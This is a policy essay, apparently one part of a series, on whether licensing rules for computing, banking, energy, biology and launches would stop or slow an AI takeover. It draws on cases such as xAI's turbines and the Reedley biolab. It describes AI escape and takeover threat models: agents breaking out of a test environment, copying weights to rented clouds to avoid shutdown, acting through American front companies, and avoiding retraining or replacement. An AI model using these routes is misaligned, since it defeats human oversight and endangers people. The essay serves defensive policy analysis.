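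The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce it when officials don't. In October 2026 a judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026) treats the decision as a limit on the president's power to excuse polluters.

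xAI also asked an appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the military relied on its Grok model for targeting. On 30 October the trial judge refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit and found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

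Neighbours, campaigners and regulators all knew that xAI had dozens of gas turbines beside a town. The turbines ran anyway because local officials accepted the company's reading of the rules and the federal government took its side in court. The first Colossus computer was working about four months after xAI began installing it, so waiting for the Memphis permit would have delayed the company by most of a year.

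### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a building inspector in the small Californian town of Reedley, saw a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found laboratory equipment, freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, she told the county and the FBI. About two months later, the FBI told her it had closed its inquiry because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. Local officials returned with a warrant in March 2023.

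The owner, Jia Bei Zhu, had been selling faulty Covid-19 tests since about August 2020, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California (*Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*). A dissatisfied customer sued in mid-2022 and got a court-ordered inspection of the company's earlier site in Fresno, which also contained pathogens. The business ran for about two years before an outsider saw inside it, and for roughly two and a half before the authorities shut it down. Several employees testified that they knew they were misleading customers but did not want to lose their jobs.

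A jury convicted Zhu of fraud and of lying to the FDA in May 2026. Reedley's city manager told ABC30 that none of the charges concerned the biological material (*Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026). Zhu has asked for a new trial, and the court has scheduled the sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

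Officials disagree about how dangerous the laboratory was. Prosecutors say that the FDA, CDC and FBI traced the pathogens to a failed attempt to make Covid-19 tests and found no risk to humans. The House committee called the risk unknowable, because the CDC identified at least 20 infectious agents by their labels, without testing the samples. The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek. The committee's point seems sound, since many of the vials had no label or only a code. The committee also reported that, apart from a freezer marked "Ebola", the labelled pathogens did not fit a weapons programme.

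The CDC found no evidence of select agents, so nobody has shown that Zhu needed the federal registration required to hold them. For most other pathogens, American law doesn't require a privately funded laboratory to tell the federal government that it has them. The committee found that Zhu's company had bought pathogens from reputable American laboratories, which had to check only buyers of select agents. A bill to close this gap had not advanced when Zhu was convicted, according to a congressman's statement carried by Capitol Releases.

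### Which requirements are hard to ignore

A licence requirement is hardest to ignore when the operator needs something from a supplier or partner that checks for the licence. Visible equipment also makes unlicensed operation easier to detect, because neighbours, competitors and journalists can report it, but enforcement still depends on the authorities acting on those reports. For other activities, the law relies mostly on punishment afterwards.

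| Activity | What an unlicensed operator runs into | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Running a reactor | Licensed fuel suppliers, and a large building site | Refusal by suppliers |
| Taking deposits as a bank | Reserve Banks and other banks that check for a charter | Refusal by other banks |
| Operating satellites | A launch company, and public tracking of objects in orbit | Refusal, if the launch company checks |
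| Launching rockets | A launch that people can see for miles | Visibility |
| Transmitting on someone else's frequencies | Complaints about interference, and signals that officials can trace | Visibility |
| Running large gas turbines | Neighbours and aerial photographs | Visibility, if officials act |
| Holding select agents | Registered laboratories that may not supply an unregistered one | Refusal, then punishment |
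| Moving other people's money | Banks, unless customers pay in digital assets | Punishment |
| Flying small drones out of sight | Few checks by sellers | Punishment |

Select agents are a mixed case, because a laboratory that already has one looks much like any other building from the street.

Punishment does little to deter an AI that expects to be beyond the reach of courts by the time a fine arrives five years later. It can still deter the people whose help the AI needs, since they could lose their businesses or go to prison if the takeover failed.

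## Which licences block the means of a takeover

Some licensing laws forbid an activity without a licence even in private. Nobody in the United States may run a reactor or hold a listed pathogen for any purpose without permission. Other licensing laws restrict only what a company offers to the public. A company without a bank charter can still spend its own money, and one without an approved medicine can still do research. An AI trying to overpower people would mostly want to use what it had rather than sell it, so a ban on unlicensed sales would seldom get in its way.

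### Renting computing power

An AI that has escaped its developer's control first needs computers. *On the Loose*, a Hyperdimensional essay about AI agents that pay their own bills, describes the cost of computing as the only limit intrinsic to AI that stops agents from copying themselves endlessly. In one incident it discusses, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have stopped the agents by cutting the power. That would not have worked if they had copied their weights to rented machines. Agents spread across dozens of cloud companies would be extremely hard to shut down.

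An American customer needs no licence to rent computing power. Cloud companies must refuse customers who are under US sanctions, but no federal rule in force appears to make them verify every customer's identity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended such a duty, which Microsoft had also proposed. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report certain deals that could let a foreigner train a large AI model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). In its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the AGORA database of AI policies lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

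Even if that rule had been in force, an AI could have avoided it by renting machines through an American company, because the rule covered foreign customers. The reports it required also concerned training, whereas an AI that already exists mainly needs machines to run copies of itself.

The United States tightened its rules on rented computing in November 2026, but the new restriction is aimed at China. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat cloud services as exports. Chinese companies could therefore rent advanced chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips instead of the service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go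 into a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An overseas data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the licence threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", counted across one data centre or several linked ones. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800 points, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. If each copy of a human-level AI needs 10^14 operations a second, as Karnofsky supposed, that many chips could run up to about 7,500 copies. A data centre could supply that much computing power to Chinese companies without needing a licence under this rule.

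The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. This is the closest American law comes to requiring providers to identify who rents their computing power. But the investigation is meant to find Chinese ownership, so an American or French company acting for an AI would pass.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further by letting the bureau require licences for remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It then went to the Senate's banking committee, according to Latham & Watkins, a law firm. The Senate had not passed it by late June, when FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) as a way to close a "dangerous loophole". This bill is also aimed at foreign adversaries.

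Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips, has added its own checks. It now requires some cloud companies to hand over their customer lists before it allocates them any chips, according to Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which relies on a report in The Information. It has also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nvidia has enough market power to demand information that the law doesn't require, but it can drop its demands whenever it likes, and they too are mainly about China.

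The European Union appears to have no general identification rule for rented computing either. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of the largest models, not on the companies that rent them computers. China is stricter. Its Cybersecurity Law makes network operators collect users' real identities for internet access and several other services, and the large Chinese cloud companies check identity documents before customers can use servers on the mainland. These checks would force an AI to find a person or company willing to open an account, but they would not limit how much computing power the account could use.

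In most places, then, the main identity check happens when the customer's bank opens the account that pays the bill. A cloud provider that accepts digital assets may not have even that protection. *On the Loose* argues that nobody should be able to open an anonymous cloud account with access to large-scale computing. This rule would be modest by banking standards and would make a hidden AI easier to trace.

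Governments can impose a new licence requirement much faster than most applicants can satisfy an existing one. The November rule took effect three days after the bureau filed it for public inspection. Earlier in 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily put export controls on the model because of its hacking abilities, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). But the November rule also formally withdrew an earlier rule, never enforced, that would have controlled exports of certain model weights.

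### The other capabilities

| Capability | What the law forbids without a licence | What needs no licence | How firm the obstacle is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Taking deposits, or moving other people's money | Earning, borrowing and investing through an ordinary account | Weak, though a bank can close the account |
| Computing power | Exporting advanced chips to certain countries and customers | Buying or renting chips inside the United States | Weak for an American customer |
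| Energy | Running a reactor or large gas turbines | Buying electricity | Firm for reactors, weak for turbines and for supply in general |
| Communications | Operating satellites, or transmitting on licensed frequencies | Internet and phone service, Wi-Fi | Weak, except for an actor that wants its own network |
| Movement and robots | Launching rockets, flying passengers for pay, flying drones out of sight | Robots on private land, chartered flights, hired lorries | Firm for rockets, weak for small drones and on the ground |
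| Biology | Holding a listed pathogen or toxin | Most other laboratory work | Firm where suppliers check, but narrow |

Licences in banking, nuclear power and telecoms mostly restrict who can own the supplier, so an AI without one could still be a customer. The supplier could cut it off, but that protects people only if the supplier discovers that the customer is an AI and acts before it finds another supplier. The licences are still worth keeping, because an AI with its own bank, reactor and satellites would be much harder to stop.

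Larger projects also need more approvals. A company may need none to rent a few hundred chips and a warehouse full of robots, but to build a large factory and a power station it needs building permits, a grid connection and probably an air permit, and its neighbours will notice the site. An AI that needed an industrial base would therefore need approval from many more officials than one that could work with existing machines.

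Biology has the law best suited to preventing harm, because it forbids possession itself, but it covers only listed agents. The new screening policy for synthetic DNA similarly leaves out buyers without federal funding. *On the Loose* also proposes banning anonymous orders, which would make the identity check universal. Of all the changes discussed here, extending screening to every buyer probably offers the most protection for the least inconvenience, since large American suppliers already support it.

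### Whether the slowest approvals matter least

The long waits for new medicines and bank charters would do little to prevent a takeover, although people who argue that bureaucracy would slow an AI down often cite them. A weapon needs no sales licence, and an AI could pay for servers and staff from an ordinary bank account. The exception is a bank with its own account at the Federal Reserve, which might be worth a long wait to an AI that expected other banks to stop serving it.

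Drug approval could even help the attacker by slowing the response. If somebody released a new disease, the companies making vaccines and treatments would have to obey the rules on trials and authorisation, and the attacker would not. Emergency authorisation shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. The large trials of the Covid-19 vaccines still took months.

Whether a licence blocks the means of a takeover depends less on how long it takes to get than on whether the law covers private use and whether suppliers refuse unlicensed customers. A reactor permit is slow to get, and it matters to an AI that wants electricity nobody else can switch off. Registering a laboratory for select agents takes about a year, and that requirement is among the most important.

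### Regulation as a brake on growth

Economists also argue about the wider question of whether regulation would stop AI from transforming the economy. Most expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, as Damon Binder acknowledges at the start of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

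The estimate relies on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Today an extra factory is little use without workers. If robots did all the work, including building more robots, the economy could put most of its output into new factories and machines. Growth would then depend on how quickly those machines could reproduce themselves. Binder applied this reasoning to the 2017 American tables, which cover 402 industries, and found a doubling time of about a year. The doubling time is still well under two years when construction delays are included.

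Growth would be slower at first because the robots and factories don't exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. In a later part of the series, Binder allowed for cheaper and faster production methods, and the central estimate was that the whole economy would double every four to eight months.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure with a simpler calculation in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so they could double their capital in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under expert AI direction might do it in a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar add that faster industrial growth would make a takeover possible sooner, because many of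 the ways an AI could overpower humanity involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

Forethought, summarising an interview with Binder, says that annual doubling holds even under "heavy regulation". Binder's own essay is more cautious, stating that regulation will undoubtedly slow deployment but that stopping growth altogether would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring state, and if one country did, its rivals would grow richer and better armed. The tables can't show how much licensing would slow growth, because they record what industries buy and not how long they wait for permits.

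A simple model shows roughly how much waiting for permission could slow growth. In the model, every new factory or machine has to wait w years for permission after its owner has paid for it. The stock of capital in operation, K, then grows at the rate K′(t) = rK(t − w), and steady growth at a rate g has to satisfy g = re^(−gw). For an economy that would double every year without a wait, r is about 0.69. A one-year wait raises its doubling time to about 19 months, and a two-year wait raises it to two years. After ten years of steady growth, the economy with the two-year wait would be 32 times its original size, instead of about 1,000 times. The same two-year wait slows a faster economy proportionally more, so one that could double every six months would take about 16 months.

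So licensing could slow an industrial explosion a great deal without stopping it. But the model overstates the effect, because everything in it has to wait for a permit, and factory robots generally don't need one.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, treat regulation as one of nine objections to the idea that AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year or more. They accept that regulation might prevent this. But they think it would generally take lasting cooperation between countries and control over many separate developers, which may not be feasible when AI is so profitable and keeps getting cheaper to train. They put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even, and one reason they aren't more confident is that they are unsure how strongly governments will regulate.

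In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. On this view, growth could be slow even if officials refused nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes uneven lags before AI comes into use.

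### What carries over to a hostile AI

This work is mostly about how fast a law-abiding economy would grow. The argument that organisations change slowly is the least relevant to a takeover, because a hostile AI doesn't need hospitals and schools to adopt it. Slow adoption would hold it back only where its plan depended on other organisations, for example if it needed a large income from customers who were slow to buy.

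Binder's argument about permissive neighbours applies much better here. A hostile AI would need only one country willing to host it, and that country might welcome the investment without knowing what it was for. Erdil and Besiroglu's point about global cooperation applies for the same reason. A strict licensing law can keep the AI's factories out of the country that passes it, but can't stop the AI from building them elsewhere.

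An AI that needed millions of robots would still have to spend years building factories and power stations, and for most of that time it would have to look like an ordinary company or have a government's support. Licences would slow it much as they slow everyone else, unless a government waived them, as in *AI 2027*. An AI that could take over with stolen or rented computers, hired people and existing weapons would avoid nearly all of these delays. Licensing is therefore a stronger defence against slow takeovers that depend on industry than against quick ones.

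### What delay is worth

A licence delays a takeover only if the plan can't go ahead without it. While waiting for approval, an AI could earn money, find recruits, look for weaknesses in software and prepare its other applications. If the licence takes eight months and the AI works at 100 times human speed, each copy can do about 67 years' worth of desk work in that time. At ten times human speed, each copy can do nearly seven years' worth.

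Still, waiting carries risks for the AI. Its developer might discover what it is doing, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. Rival systems would also be catching up. The 2022 critique of Karnofsky put the lead of the first developer of human-level AI at perhaps six months to two years, and an eight-month wait would use up at least a third of that.

Defenders can do useful general work in the same eight months, such as repairing software. But they don't know which attack to prepare for, while the AI knows what it is planning. To gain much from the delay, they need to learn something about the plan from the application, and somebody has to act on it.

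Bunq's unexplained starting capital contributed to the OCC's refusal. The authorities also knew about xAI's turbines and the Reedley laboratory, but at first this information made little difference.

If an application had a 50% chance of containing a clue, an official had a 50% chance of understanding it, and the agency had a 50% chance of acting in time, a single application would stop the plan 12.5% of the time. Five independent applications would raise the chance to about 49%, so several modest obstacles can add up to a serious one. In practice the chance would be lower, because no agency is responsible for putting the clues together. An AI would also prefer a plan that needed few applications.

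Agencies could learn more by asking every applicant which AI systems make or shape its decisions. *On the Loose* proposes a broader measure, giving every AI agent a permanent identifier so that others can tell whether it acts for a responsible person. Sellers could then refuse to deal with agents known to be criminal, and the law could stop agents that don't act for a human from buying property or operating heavy machinery. The essay opposes a complete ban on independent agents because a ban would push them towards crime.

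The essay admits that nobody is close to building such a system. The system would also depend on people being unwilling to lend an AI their names, and the essay's author has met people, some with considerable resources, who say they intend to release independent agents.
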